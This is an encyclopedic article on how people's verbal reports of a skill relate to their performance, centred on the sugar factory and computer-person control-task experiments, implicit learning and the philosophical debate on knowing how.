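# Verbal self-report and actual skill: when explaining and performing come apart

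## Skill, verbal report and what it means for one to track the other

A verbal self-report is an agent's account, in words, of how it does something or how well it does it. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how well such reports match what people can do, mostly using control tasks, in which a person repeatedly sets an input to bring a changing system to a target and keep it there. In the best-known task, the system is a simulated sugar factory and the input is the size of its workforce. Some learners control a system well but cannot answer questions about it, while others learn the answers without getting better at controlling it. These findings, and the disputes over them, bear on how much to rely on an agent's description of its own competence. Researchers have recently begun to study how well the self-reports of language models (AI systems that produce text) match their abilities.

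Many people who can ride a bicycle cannot explain how they do it. To turn right, a rider first presses the handlebars briefly to the left, which tips the bicycle to the right, and then steers into the lean. Many people who do this every day would say that they turn right by turning the handlebars right. Speech is an even more common example. *Implicit learning* (Dienes and Berry, 1997) points out that most people learn to produce and recognise grammatical sentences in their native language without being able to state its rules. But people can explain some skills. Someone who has just solved an algebra problem, for example, can usually list the steps.

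### What an agent can report

A cyclist can report on how she rides, how a bicycle behaves, or how well she rides. A report of how she rides describes her own procedure: where she looks, what she does with her hands, and when she brakes. A report of how a bicycle behaves has the same right answer whoever is riding. A report of how well she rides is a self-assessment, such as a prediction that she will get round the next corner without putting a foot down.

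A skilled person may be right about whether she can do something but wrong about how she does it or how her equipment is built. Suppose a courier who has ridden through city traffic for ten years says, correctly, that she can take the next right-hand corner at speed. When a friend asks how, she says she simply turns the handlebars to the right, leaving out the press to the left that starts the turn. She then sketches her bicycle from memory and draws the chain around both wheels, which would make it impossible to steer.

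The courier is imaginary, but real people make similar mistakes. The psychologist Lawson reported in *The science of cycology* (2006) that people make frequent and serious mistakes about the basic design of a bicycle, such as putting the chain round both wheels. According to NPR Illinois (2015), over a quarter of participants in one of her studies chose the wrong position for the chain, and 43 percent did in another. Bicycle experts and people who had a real bicycle in front of them during the test made fewer errors, but they still made some.

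Experimenters collect explanations in two formats. A free report is an open description in the agent's own words, and a cued report is a set of answers to specific questions, often multiple choice. The format affects how much knowledge a report reveals. Dienes and Berry describe an experiment they ran with Donald Broadbent in 1991, in which people looked for ten minutes at strings of letters that followed hidden rules and then sorted new strings by whether they obeyed the rules. They sorted 63 percent correctly, where guessing would give 50. Afterwards they described the rules or strategies they had used as fully as they could. When the experimenters applied the stated rules mechanically to the sorting task, the score was 53 percent, so the descriptions accounted for three of the thirteen points by which people had beaten chance.

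That shortfall has more than one possible cause. Free report is an insensitive measure, as Dienes and Berry themselves note. People often report on a second attempt what they left out on the first, and someone with many half-trusted hunches may not retrieve them all. Cued questions can elicit some of what an open description misses.

### Tracking and dissociation

A report tracks a skill if it varies with the skill across agents, tasks or stages of learning, whether or not the report is true. If every pilot in a class overrates his landings by the same ten points, the ratings are false but still track the skill perfectly. Correct answers about how a wing produces lift don't track skill if every pilot gives the same one. In Lawson's study, experts answered questions about the bicycle chain better than other participants did, so the answers tracked cycling expertise to some degree, even though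 many of them were poor.

A dissociation is a failure of tracking with a known cause, in which some factor changes performance or report without changing the other. In a hypothetical experiment, learners hold a simulated greenhouse at a target temperature for forty trials by setting a heater, and then answer ten questions about how the greenhouse responds. One group has extra practice beforehand, another has a lesson on how the greenhouse works, and a comparison group has neither. The table gives invented figures for the average gain of the first two groups over the comparison group.

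| | Performance (trials on target, of 40) | Report (questions right, of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra practice | +14 | 0 |
| Instruction | 0 | +5 |

The effect of practice is a single dissociation, and so is the effect of instruction. Together they form a double dissociation, which is stronger evidence because either result alone is easy to explain away. People's answers to the ten questions improved after the lesson, which makes it harder to argue that practice also taught them something about the greenhouse but the questions were too hard or too coarse to detect it. Practice improved performance on the control task, so the failure of instruction cannot be because improvement was impossible. A double dissociation does not settle whether performance and report draw on two separate stores of knowledge or on different parts of one.

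The patient known as HM shows a single dissociation. Surgeons had removed his hippocampus and neighbouring tissue to relieve his epilepsy, and he could no longer form memories of new facts or events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* recounts that he nevertheless got better, over ten trials, at tracing a five-pointed star that he could see only in a mirror. The practice added nothing to the facts he could state. But before each trial somebody had to tell HM again what the task was, and he could not begin it intentionally until then, so some philosophers argue that factual knowledge did contribute to his performance.

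A low correlation between performance and report is a weaker finding, and writers on the subject can easily slide from one to the other. A correlation describes how two measures vary together in a group of people; it says nothing about what would change either of them. It can also be low for dull reasons. Everyone in the group may be about equally skilled, or the measures may be noisy. If the reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that is not noise, then under the usual assumption that the noise in one measure is unrelated to the noise in the other,

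observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of performance × reliability of report).

If the true correlation between skill and verbal report is 0.6, and the reliabilities are 0.64 for the skill test and 0.25 for the questionnaire, the observed correlation will be about 0.24. An experimenter may then conclude that people have little idea what they are doing, when the problem is an unreliable questionnaire.

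A dissociation can also occur without a low correlation. Suppose that performance and report correlate at 0.6 among beginners, and that practice then raises every learner's score by fourteen trials but doesn't change their answers. The correlation is still 0.6, because adding a constant to every score doesn't affect it. Report still tracks differences in skill between learners, but it has failed to track each learner's improvement.

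### Knowing how and knowing that

Philosophers argued about skill and explanation well before psychologists built control tasks. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) gave the classic statement of the distinction between knowing how to do something and knowing that something is the case. He was attacking what he called the intellectualist legend, the doctrine that a person acts intelligently only by first considering some truth about what to do and then putting it into practice. Ryle argued instead that "efficient practice precedes the theory of it." A wit, for example, can make good jokes and spot bad ones without having a recipe for either, and people reasoned correctly before Aristotle wrote down the rules of reasoning.

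His main objection was that this view leads to a regress. Considering a truth is itself something one can do well or badly. A man about to rescue a swimmer has to recall a relevant maxim and then fit it to the tide and the distance. If doing anything intelligently required an earlier act of intelligent considering, that act would require another before it, and so on without end, so the man could never begin the rescue.

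The regress argument counts against the idea that people must consult their knowledge before they use it, but less against the idea that skill consists of knowledge. Someone leaving a room turns the knob without thinking, but surely still knows that turning it opens the door. This leaves room for Stanley and Williamson's view in *Knowing How* (2001) that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their account, a woman knows how to ride a bicycle when she knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride.

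This account seems to make knowing how too easy. Suppose a swimming instructor points to a swimmer and truthfully tells a beginner that this is a way he could swim too. The beginner now knows a fact of the required form, but he may still be unable to swim. Stanley and Williamson's defenders answer that he must also grasp the way of swimming under a "practical mode of presentation", roughly, in a form that a body can carry out. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that this does not solve the problem. Other critics suspect that the phrase is just another name for knowing how. Their suspicion is reasonable, because if the only test of whether someone has the practical mode is whether he can swim, the phrase explains very little.

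Ryle would not find it odd that a skilled rider cannot explain how she rides. People learn to explain just as they learn to ride, and being good at riding does not guarantee being good at explaining. Stanley and Williamson must hold that she knows some fact about how she rides, but not that she can put it into words. Stanley's example is a punch-drunk boxer who can only act out his moves and say that this is how he fights a left-hander. On this view, the boxer knows a fact but can express it only by pointing.

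Both views therefore allow for an expert who cannot explain her skill. She is a problem only for someone who also assumes that all factual knowledge can be put into words. Opponents of Stanley and Williamson often make this assumption, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as poorly motivated. So an experiment in which skilled learners fail a questionnaire cannot by itself decide between the two accounts of knowing how. The choice between them hardly matters to someone deciding whether to trust what the learners say.

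### From performance to competence

Performance is how well an agent does on the task itself, for example the number of trials on target. Competence is what the agent is able to do, and a single performance may understate it. A skilled courier can fall on black ice, and a pianist with a broken wrist is still a pianist despite being unable to play. Philosophers distinguish a general ability from the ability to exercise it in the current circumstances. A performance can also overstate competence. A beginner can have a lucky run, and a learner who copes with a system in its ordinary states may lose control when it enters an unusual one.

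An observer needs many performances under varied conditions to measure competence properly, and seldom has them. According to *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026), people usually see only a small part of someone's past performance, often under routine conditions, but must still decide whether to board the plane or take the doctor's advice. The paper proposes that the concept of understanding substitutes for a full record. People look for signs of understanding, such as the ability to give a principled explanation, and infer that the competence will hold up when conditions change. If that is right, people often rely on a good explanation in place of a track record, so it matters a good deal whether explanation and skill go together.

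The experiments on control tasks supply the starting point for an argument that they often do not:

1. Performance and report can change separately.
2. Where they did so, the report test asked for the knowledge that the performance used.
3. What holds of explanation (reports of how one does a task, or of how the system behaves) holds of self-assessment too.
4. What holds of people on control tasks holds of other skills and other agents.

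Therefore, self-report alone is not reliable evidence of competence.

The word "alone" limits the conclusion, so a report may still add something to a record of past performance. The requirement in the premises that the report test target the right knowledge comes from David Shanks and Mark St. John, who criticised this whole line of research in 1994. They held that failing a test shows that knowledge is unconscious only if the test meets two conditions, which Dienes and Berry set out. The test must tap exactly the knowledge that improved performance, and it must be sensitive enough to detect all the relevant knowledge the person is conscious of having. If a learner has memorised what to do in a dozen situations and the experimenter tests them on the general rule, they will fail even though they have hidden nothing and have access to everything they learned.

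Self-assessment needs its own premise because knowing something differs from knowing that one knows it. A person may state a rule correctly but believe that she is guessing. Someone may also assess a judgement accurately without being able to explain it, as when a native speaker is rightly certain that a sentence is ungrammatical but has no idea why. Evidence about explanations therefore does not automatically apply to calibration, the match between an agent's stated chances of success and its actual success rates.

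The last premise extends the argument beyond the laboratory. In control tasks, volunteers practise on an artificial system that is new to them, usually for about an hour. People most want trustworthy reports about skills that take years to acquire, such as a surgeon's or a pilot's, and language models acquire their skills in an entirely different way.

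## The sugar factory experiments of Berry and Broadbent

In 1977 the British psychologist Donald Broadbent described an experiment in which people ran the transport system of a simulated city. They controlled how many passengers each bus carried and how much parking space was free by setting the interval between buses entering the city and the price of parking. With practice they did this reasonably well, but Broadbent remarked that "their ability to answer questions about the system was surprisingly poor" (quoted in Buchner, Funke and Berry, 1995, *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*).

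Buchner (1995), in *Basic Topics and Approaches to the Study of Complex Problem Solving*, explains that Broadbent was dissatisfied with the theories of the day, which could not account for how people control "buildings, equipment, manpower and consumable supplies." His simulated city ran on just two simultaneous linear equations so that he could analyse what people were doing. Other psychologists preferred more realistic simulations. In Germany, Dietrich Dörner and colleagues had people govern Lohhausen, a simulated town with more than 2,000 interconnected variables, over eight two-hour sessions, and told them only to make sure that it prospered. It is hard to say what a good mayor of Lohhausen ought to know about the town, whereas an experimenter using two equations can mark every answer about the system right or wrong.

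The 1977 finding left room for doubt, because people may answer questions badly when the questions are hard, and a poor score after practice does not show whether practice improved the answers. Broadbent later tested for a dissociation at Oxford with Dianne Berry. *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (Berry and Broadbent, 1984) reported three experiments with two new control tasks: a sugar factory and a conversation with a computer "person".

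### How the factory works

The participant plays the manager of a sugar factory. On each trial she enters a number from 1 to 12, which stands for hundreds of workers, and the computer shows how much sugar they have made, from 1,000 to 12,000 tons. Her job is to bring output to 9,000 tons and keep it there. The factory starts with 600 workers and an output of 6,000 tons. If workers are in hundreds and sugar is in thousands of tons, the rule is

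output = 2 × workers − previous output + noise.

The noise is −1, 0 or +1, each equally likely. Any result below 1 becomes 1, and any result above 12 becomes 12 (Dienes and Fahey, *The role of implicit memory in controlling a dynamic system*). Because of the noise, experimenters count an output of 8, 9 or 10 as a hit. Fum and Stocco (2003), in *Outcome Evaluation and Procedural Knowledge in Implicit Learning*, point out that the experimenters do not tell participants this. A participant who scores a hit with 8,000 tons therefore thinks she has missed.

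She does not know the equation either. She might reason that 9,000 tons will take 900 workers. Without the noise, the first trial gives 2 × 9 − 6 = 12, which is too much. She enters 9 again to see whether output will settle, and gets 18 − 12 = 6. Output keeps alternating between 12 and 6 for as long as she enters 9. Other numbers have the same effect. If output is P and she enters W twice in a row, output goes first to 2W − P and then to 2W − (2W − P) = P, unless it hits one of the limits.

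A lucky hit therefore seldom lasts. If output stands at 3 and she happens to enter 6, output rises to 9. If she then naturally enters 6 again, it drops back to 3. This was part of the design. Dienes and Berry explain that because output depends on the previous output as well as on the workforce, people are more likely to have to control it continuously, and less likely to hit the target by chance and stay there by retyping the same number.

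Taatgen and Wallach (2002), in *Whether Skill Acquisition is Rule or Instance Based*, cite an analysis in which a few rules of thumb accounted for 86 percent of the first ten numbers that participants entered for the workforce. Under these rules, people started with 7, 8 or 9. When output was too low, they kept the workforce the same or added one or two hundred workers, and when it was too high, they kept it the same or cut a similar number. When output was on target, they changed the workforce by at most a hundred.

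That would be a sensible way to run a real factory, but it quickly goes wrong in this one. A manager who starts with a workforce of 8 gets 16 − 6 = 10, which is slightly too much, so she cuts the workforce to 7 and gets 14 − 10 = 4. She then raises the workforce to 9, and the equation gives 14, which the upper limit reduces to 12. She cuts the workforce to 7 again and gets 2. After four reasonable decisions, her distance from the target has grown from 3 to 7.

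The rule that works comes straight from the equation. To make the next output 9, she needs 2 × workers − previous output = 9, so

workers = (previous output + 9) ÷ 2.

This is the number halfway between the present output and the target.

| Present output | Halfway to 9 | Workers to enter | Next output, before noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 7 or 8 | 8 or 10 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
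| 12 | 10.5 | 10 or 11 | 8 or 10 |

The bottom row is the least intuitive. A manager who has reached 12 by employing 900 workers has too much sugar, yet she needs to hire one or two hundred more people. This trial's large output will reduce the next one's, and the extra workers will make up for that reduction.

Even a manager who knows the rule will sometimes miss. Suppose she starts at 6 and enters 8, which should give 10, but noise of +1 makes it 11, a miss. She then enters 10, halfway between 11 and 9. That should give 9, and noise of −1 makes it 8, a hit. From 8 she enters 9 and gets 10 with no noise, another hit. When the present output is odd, she can aim at 9 and the noise cannot push the result out of range. When it is even, the halfway point falls between two inputs, so she has to aim at 8 or 10, and the noise pushes one result in three out of range. Odd and even outputs come up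 about equally often in the long run, so a manager who always follows the rule gets about 25 hits in thirty trials.

At the other extreme, someone who entered numbers at random would hit the target on about one trial in eight, or three or four times in thirty. Many simple habits are no better. Fum and Stocco built a computer model that chose among several of them, and found that repeating the previous entry succeeded about 11 percent of the time. Moving halfway towards the upper limit when output was too low, or halfway towards the lower limit when it was too high, succeeded about 1 percent of the time.

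Entering 9 every time is an exception. Without noise, output alternates endlessly between 12 and 6. Noise makes the swing wider or narrower at random, and when it is narrow, output can stay between 8 and 10 for several trials. A manager who always enters 9 can expect about ten hits in thirty trials. A score of ten is well above chance, but it does not require any understanding of the factory.

### The computer person

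The other task put the same equation into a conversation. Geddes (1997), in *The effects of learning goals on implicit and explicit learning*, describes a participant and a computer character called Clegg taking turns to display one of twelve attitudes. The computer numbers these from 1 (Very Rude) to 12 (Loving), with Polite at 6 and Very Friendly at 9. The participant has to make Clegg Very Friendly and keep him that way.

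Geddes gives a sample exchange in which Clegg overreacts. Clegg opens with Polite, the participant replies with Very Polite, and Clegg becomes Friendly (14 − 6 = 8). The participant tries Very Friendly, and Clegg becomes Affectionate (18 − 8 = 10). Both responses count as hits. The participant then cools to Polite, perhaps to calm him slightly, and Clegg becomes Very Cool. He is Loving on the next turn, but another Polite reply makes him Very Rude. An Indifferent reply then makes him Very Friendly (10 − 1 = 9).

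People may expect that more workers will make more sugar, or that Clegg will be kind if they are kind to him. Both expectations are partly right, since a higher input does raise the next output, but they leave out that the previous output is subtracted. Because people bring different expectations to a factory and to a conversation, a result that appears in both tasks is unlikely to come from what they already believe about factories or manners.

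### Practice

In Berry and Broadbent's first experiment, practice made people better at controlling both the factory and the computer person, but it had no effect on their ability to answer questions about them.

Participants answered the questions in a written questionnaire after the task. In a typical item, the factory had employed 600 workers and produced 6,000 tons, and was about to employ 900 workers. The participant had to choose the next output from a list. The answer is 12,000 tons, before noise, and the earlier workforce does not affect it. In other items, participants saw three successive pairs of inputs and outputs and had to predict the output that would follow a new input. All these items reversed the task itself, in which participants had a target output and had to find the workforce that would produce it.

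Berry and Broadbent also asked people to write down how they had tried to reach the target and stay there. According to Dienes and Berry, many gave no answer and protested that they were "unable to put it into words." Others wrote remarks such as "increasing and decreasing the work force to change the sugar level." Good and bad managers both do this, and somebody taking over the factory would not learn from the remark when to increase the workforce or by how much.

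Improvement varied across later versions of the sugar factory. Buchner and colleagues repeated the first experiment with 38 students in Bonn, who completed two blocks of thirty trials. They averaged 7.6 hits in the first block and 9.1 in the second, a gain that could be due to chance. Their scores were somewhat lower than those of 1984, and the gain was smaller. Dienes and Fahey found a clearer improvement among twenty volunteers, from 8.2 hits in a block of forty trials to 13.0 in the next. Fum and Stocco report an average rise from 7.3 to 9.3 hits for the same target.

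Practice seems to help, but these people were far from mastering the factory. The best student in Bonn scored 19 hits in the second block, against about 25 for perfect play. The average student did slightly worse than someone who entered 9 on every trial.

The students also knew something about how the factory worked. Buchner and colleagues asked them twelve questions and counted answers within one step of the correct one as right. The students got five right on average, but would have got at most three by picking outputs at random. The first experiment is better described as a modest gain in control with no matching gain in correct answers than as expert control by people who knew nothing.

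### Instruction

In the second experiment, Berry and Broadbent gave some people a detailed verbal explanation of the principles of the system. These people answered more of the questions correctly than people without the explanation, but they controlled the system no better.

This is surprising, because anyone who fully understands how output depends on the workforce and the previous output can derive the halfway rule with one line of algebra. The result also makes the first experiment more informative by showing that the questions could be answered. If practised managers had been relying on the kind of knowledge that the questions test, giving people that knowledge should have made them better managers. They may still have had the knowledge but not used it, and the third experiment gives some support to this.

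### Thinking aloud

In the third experiment, Berry and Broadbent combined instruction with concurrent verbalization, or talking about a task while doing it, and this time control scores rose significantly. Talking without instruction affected neither control scores nor answers to questions about the task.

So an explanation can improve control if people also talk as they work. Talking may keep the explanation in mind when they choose a number. It did not help people who had received no instruction, though it should have if it worked by slowing people down and making them more careful.

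That last finding is less secure than the others. *The effects of concurrent verbalization on performance* (1989) describes an experiment in which talking and a graph of the system's behaviour each improved control of a dynamic system. The paper suggests that both help people take in the available information, so someone who already has a graph gains little from talking. This might explain why earlier studies had found no effect. Buchner and colleagues, who kept close to the original factory task, showed their participants a graph of past output. If Berry and Broadbent's participants also had one, it could have hidden a benefit from talking.

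### The double dissociation

The first two experiments showed the double dissociation. Practice improved people's control of the task but not their answers to questions about it, and instruction improved their answers but not their control. These results from real participants follow the same pattern as the invented greenhouse figures.

Half of the pattern consists of effects that Berry and Broadbent looked for and did not find, but these effects may have been too small for their experiments to detect. Their questionnaire was shorter than the twelve items that Buchner and colleagues later used, and a short questionnaire is a coarse measure. If practice had enabled people to answer one more question in every ten, Berry and Broadbent could easily have missed it. They did detect that instruction improved answers, so practice probably improved them less, if at all. Similarly, they detected that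 practice improved control scores, so instruction probably improved those scores less, if at all.

Berry and Broadbent took the results as a sign of implicit learning, in which people get better at a task without being able to say what they have learned. Berry was still cautious in 1993, writing that people might perform these tasks "in some implicit manner" under certain conditions. Broadbent had gone further in a 1988 paper with Hayes, which proposed two modes of learning. One is selective and takes effort, and it produces knowledge that people can report. The other passively gathers information about which events occur together, without producing reportable knowledge. On this view, practice in the sugar factory works mainly through the passive mode, while a questionnaire tests what people have learned through the selective one.

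The double dissociation fits this proposal but does not require it. If there are two modes, the third experiment shows that they can interact, because people who talked as they worked used an explanation to improve their control. Another reason Berry and Broadbent suspected separate modes was that the people who controlled the systems best tended to answer the questions worst. Some researchers took this to mean that each kind of learning can interfere with the other.

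## When learners become able to explain what they do

Berry and Broadbent gave people their questionnaire after practice, so it showed only what they could report at that point. Someone who cannot explain the sugar factory after sixty trials might be able to after two hundred. To find out, an experimenter has to collect explanations repeatedly while the skill is developing and grade them.

In *Insight without awareness* (1989), Stanley (a psychologist, not the philosopher), Mathews and colleagues graded each explanation by giving it to a stranger and seeing how well the stranger then did the task.

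### Instructions for a stranger

The learners controlled either the sugar factory or the computer person for 200 trials, in twenty blocks of ten. After every block, they gave complete instructions on how to do the task. The experimenters transcribed the instructions and had newcomers who had never practised try the task, each following one learner's instructions (a "yoked" design). They used each newcomer's score to measure how informative the instructions were.

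Some learners improved suddenly, but their instructions did not become more useful at the same time, as they should have if the learners had just worked out a rule and begun to apply it. According to Dienes and Fahey, instructions helped newcomers only if they came at least four blocks after the learner's improvement. For example, a learner might hit the target about twice per block for six blocks, then five times per block from the seventh. Newcomers would do no better with her seventh set of instructions than with her sixth. Her eleventh set, given forty trials after the seventh, would be the first to help.

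Dienes and Berry conclude that learners act on their knowledge well before they can explain it. But caution could also delay their explanations. A learner who suspects that she should hire more people when output is too high may test the idea for several blocks before recommending it to a stranger, even though she was aware of it all along. An experimenter could check this by asking learners for their guesses as well as their firm advice.

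Some of the sudden improvements may also have been luck, because each block had only ten trials. Someone with a steady one-in-four chance of a hit on each trial will score five or more in about one block in thirteen, and has about an 80 percent chance of doing so at least once in twenty blocks. If some of the improvements were lucky blocks, the learners had no new skill to describe in the instructions that followed, and the delay would seem longer than it was. But luck does not explain why later instructions helped newcomers, so by then the learners did know something useful.

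### What the stranger's score measures

An experimenter who writes a questionnaire must decide in advance what kind of knowledge to look for. Berry and Broadbent asked learners to predict output, which a manager may never need to do. A learner who gives instructions can include whatever she uses, whether it is a rule, a habit or a list of cases, and the experimenter scores the instructions by the hits they produce on the same task. Using instructions as the test goes a long way towards meeting Shanks and St. John's demand that a test tap the right knowledge. It does less to meet their demand that the test be sensitive, because people leave things out of free reports such as instructions.

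A newcomer can also do badly with good instructions. Scores from other groups in the study give an idea of how badly. Slusarz and Sun (2001), in *The Interaction of Explicit and Implicit Learning*, list the average number of hits in a block of ten trials:

| | Sugar factory | Computer person |
|---|---|---|
| Practised in silence | 1.97 | 2.85 |
| Gave instructions after each block | 2.57 | 3.75 |
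| Received the halfway rule | 4.00 | 5.91 |
| Saw twelve correct examples | 4.63 | 5.33 |

The halfway rule is the best possible instruction for the sugar factory task. A manager who followed it exactly would get about eight hits in ten, but the people who received it averaged four. That is still twice the score of those who practised in silence, so verbal advice can help with this task, and a newcomer who gains nothing from a learner's instructions has probably received poor ones. Since even the best instruction produced only about four hits per block, experimenters should judge a newcomer's score against that figure rather than eight.

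These scores also clarify why Berry and Broadbent's instruction had not helped. It covered the principles of the system but, unlike the halfway rule, did not specify what to enter.

The people who saw twelve examples, each pairing a situation with its correct response, did about as well as those who received the rule. A useful explanation can therefore be a list of cases. A learner whose skill consists of a look-up table, a store of particular situations and the responses that worked in them, would have no rule to give and would find it tedious to list the whole table after every block.

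Giving instructions also improved learners' control of both systems, and their advantage over those who practised in silence was statistically significant. Having to explain the task may have made them look for rules or notice their mistakes. The four-block delay was measured in people who had been asked to explain themselves twenty times, so it might be longer in people who practise without being asked.

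### Explanations as computer programs

In *The effects of concurrent verbalization on performance in a dynamic systems task*, McGeorge and Burton (1989) used a computer instead of a newcomer to test the rules of thumb that participants reported. Where they could, they translated the rules directly into computer procedures and ran these on the task, so that the rules were followed exactly and never abandoned. Only about a third of participants reported rules that did at least as well as the participants themselves had done.

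This fits the yoked results, since most people could do more than they reported. It also shows that some people could give an adequate account quite early. McGeorge and Burton noticed that some participants seemed to develop verbal knowledge after relatively few exchanges with the system, and suggested that this might be the start of a mental model of how the system works.

A simulation also has drawbacks. A person can understand advice such as "adjust the workforce gently", but it can't be run as a program until someone decides how much is gentle. A rule can also match a participant's score without being the rule she used. An average student in Bonn could have made varied choices throughout, written "always employ 900 workers", and passed the test. So fewer than a third of people may have correctly described their own method.

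In other tasks, explanations lag less far behind performance. Mathews and colleagues (1989) used the yoked method with a task in which learners sorted letter strings that followed hidden rules. The learners completed 800 trials, found out after each one whether they were right, and gave full instructions after every ten. Dienes and Berry report that the yoked participants scored well above chance and improved from block to block as the learners did, but always scored lower than the learners. The instructions therefore improved as the learners' skill grew, but never conveyed all of it. Dienes and Fahey also mention tasks in which people's instructions fully account for their performance from the start.

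### Salience

Berry and Broadbent had already proposed a reason for such differences. In experiments published in 1987 and 1988, they examined salience, which is how easily a learner can notice the link between an action and its effect. They made two new versions of the computer person, with the same twelve attitudes and the same target, Very Friendly (9). In the unlagged version,

output = present input − 2 + noise,

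and in the lagged version,

output = previous input − 2 + noise.

The noise is again −1, 0 or +1. Both equations are simpler than the sugar factory's, and the same strategy works perfectly for both. A participant who always enters 11 gets 8, 9 or 10 every time, and all three count as hits. In the lagged version, the strategy starts working one turn later.

The lag makes this much harder to discover. The table shows how the computer person in each version would respond, without noise, to the same four inputs if the participant's previous input had been 6.

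| Participant's input | Unlagged output | Lagged output |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 12 | 10 | 6 |
| 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 11 | 9 | 4 |

In the unlagged version, he is always two steps cooler than the participant, and she may well notice this within a few turns. In the lagged version, he is only Polite when she is Loving, then becomes Affectionate when she cools to Polite. She could reasonably conclude that he likes people who keep their distance. She can find the true rule in the table only by comparing each output with the input on the line above.

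Participants correctly answered questions about the unlagged version but had difficulty with the lagged one. Berry and Broadbent (1988) concluded that salience is crucial to whether performance and explicit knowledge go together. In the sugar factory task, the influence of the previous output similarly obscures the effect of the workforce.

Berry and Broadbent also tested whether looking for a rule helps. Forty-eight people, in four groups of twelve, did three sets of twenty trials with either the unlagged or the lagged version. After the first set, the experimenters told half of the people in each version that the computer person was responding to them, and that it might help to work out exactly how. In the second set, the people who had been told this did better than the comparison group in the unlagged version and worse in the lagged one. Before the third set, the experimenters told the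 same people which input mattered, and they did better than the comparison group in both versions.

So people could use an explanation of the lagged task when they received one. Searching for an explanation themselves hurt their performance, at least over twenty trials, perhaps because they found wrong rules and followed them. The search might have helped in a longer experiment.

Another of Berry and Broadbent's experiments makes it less likely that people in the lagged task had grasped the rule but could not put it into words. The experiment used the same lagged equation in four tasks, two involving a computer person and two involving transport (a bus and a train). Practice on one task helped people control the other task of the same kind, but practice with a computer person did not help with transport, or the reverse. Someone who had grasped that the system responds one turn late should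 have been able to use that in all four tasks, whether or not she could say it. Telling people how two similar tasks were connected reduced the benefit of practice.

Slusarz and Sun's computer model suggests how a lag could delay an explanation. One part of the model is a neural network that gradually learns which inputs succeed. The other part tests explicit rules and discards those that fail too often. It starts with rules that relate the output to the present input, moves on to rules about the previous input only when all of the first set have failed, and then tries rules that combine the present input with the previous output. The rule for the unlagged person is in the first set, the one for the lagged person is in the second, and the one for the sugar factory is in the third. The network can already be improving while the explicit part is still testing wrong rules.

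The model reproduced the benefit of giving instructions and, more weakly, the opposite effects of searching for a rule in the two versions. This shows that the mechanism could work, but it is weak evidence that people learn this way, because Slusarz and Sun chose the kinds of rule and their order with these experiments in mind. They also compared the model with people's average scores and did not test whether its rules appeared four blocks after a sudden improvement.

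### Replications of the salience effect

Hayes and Broadbent, who proposed the two modes of learning in 1988, had results that seemed to rule out a simpler explanation for why people answered questions about the lagged task badly, which is that the task was harder and they had learned less. Partway through the task, they reversed the rule without warning, so that the computer person became about two steps warmer than the relevant input instead of two steps cooler. The right input for Very Friendly changed from 11 to 7. The reversal disrupted people's control of the lagged version but not of the unlagged one, as it should if only people in the unlagged version had a rule they could revise. When people also had to do a demanding memory task, they instead learned the reversed rule more easily in the lagged version.

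That flip was the important result, because distraction should not make the harder task the easier one. Later experiments did not reproduce it. Like Hayes and Broadbent, Green and Shanks (1993) found that people coped better with the reversal in the unlagged version, but they found the same advantage when people also had a second task to do. They argued that the lagged version was simply more difficult. Sanderson (1990) found a similar pattern, although the difference was not statistically significant.

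These failures weaken the case for two modes of learning, but not the practical finding that people can explain the unlagged task and have trouble explaining the lagged one. The cause could be a separate mode of learning or just the difficulty of the lagged task. To find out which, an experimenter could give people extra practice on the lagged task until they controlled it as well as others controlled the unlagged one, and then compare the two groups' explanations.

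### When skill and explanation agree

Sanderson (1989), in *Verbalizable knowledge and skilled task performance*, examined when people's performance matches their verbal knowledge, when it does not, and how to interpret each case. In four experiments, people had to solve equations by trial and error without knowing the form of the equations.

Whether learners can explain what they do depends partly on what they are asked. Dienes and Berry credit Sanderson, along with Shanks and St. John, with the argument that people may not need to predict how a system will respond to a change in order to control it. If so, people who control the system well but predict badly may have no knowledge of how it works, hidden or otherwise. Performance and report are more likely to agree when people are asked about something they had to know to succeed.

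Counting only correct answers can also hide changes in what a participant understands. The participant who thinks that the lagged computer person likes people who keep their distance has a mental model and answers according to it, but she may get the same score as someone who is guessing. If she later drops the idea without replacing it, her score may not change.

Learners also seem to become better able to explain what they do after longer practice. Squire and Frambach (1990) gave the sugar factory task to people with amnesia, who have difficulty forming memories they can consciously recall. They did as well as other people in the first session but worse in the second. Squire and Frambach suggested that by then the others were building up explicit knowledge and using it to improve further. This would fit with Stanley's learners scoring higher when they had to give instructions. However,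 the people with amnesia may also have forgotten more between sessions, which could produce the same gap.

Age may affect how well people can explain a task more than how well they perform it. Myers and Connor (1992) found that people aged 30 to 59 controlled the simulated sugar factory as well as people aged 16 to 19, but answered fewer of the standard questions about it correctly. Two people who perform equally well may therefore differ in how well they can explain what they do.

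*Learning in Dynamic Simulation Games; Using Performance as a Measure* (Bakken, 1989) compared players' results with their written reports in a game based on an economic problem in which short-term results mislead players about what will happen later. Players who did better also understood the game better. The best players mentioned specific worries about the future state of the system, while weaker players were less likely to think ahead. Bakken noted that this was contrary to Broadbent's findings, but the game also made different demands. Players had to plan for delayed effects by thinking about how the system would behave, so the knowledge they needed to play well was close to the knowledge they needed to write a good report.

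## What people know who can control a system but cannot state its rule

A manager who scores more hits after practice must have learned something, even if she cannot state a rule. In 1986 Broadbent, FitzGerald and Broadbent proposed that she has learned a look-up table of situations she has met and the responses that worked in them. In their account, when output changes, she finds the most similar stored situation and repeats what she did then. As Dienes and Fahey describe the proposal, people who can explain a system have a mental model of how it works, while people who can only control it remember particular events.

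### A table for the sugar factory

Suppose a manager stores an entry each time output is 8, 9 or 10 thousand tons. Here is an imaginary run of nine trials, with noise.

| Trial | Output before | Workers entered | Output after | Entry stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 10 | at 6, enter 8 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 4 | none |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 11 | none |
| 4 | 11 | 8 | 6 | none |
| 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 | at 6, enter 8 (again) |
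| 6 | 9 | 9 | 10 | at 9, enter 9 |
| 7 | 10 | 9 | 8 | at 10, enter 9 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 | none |
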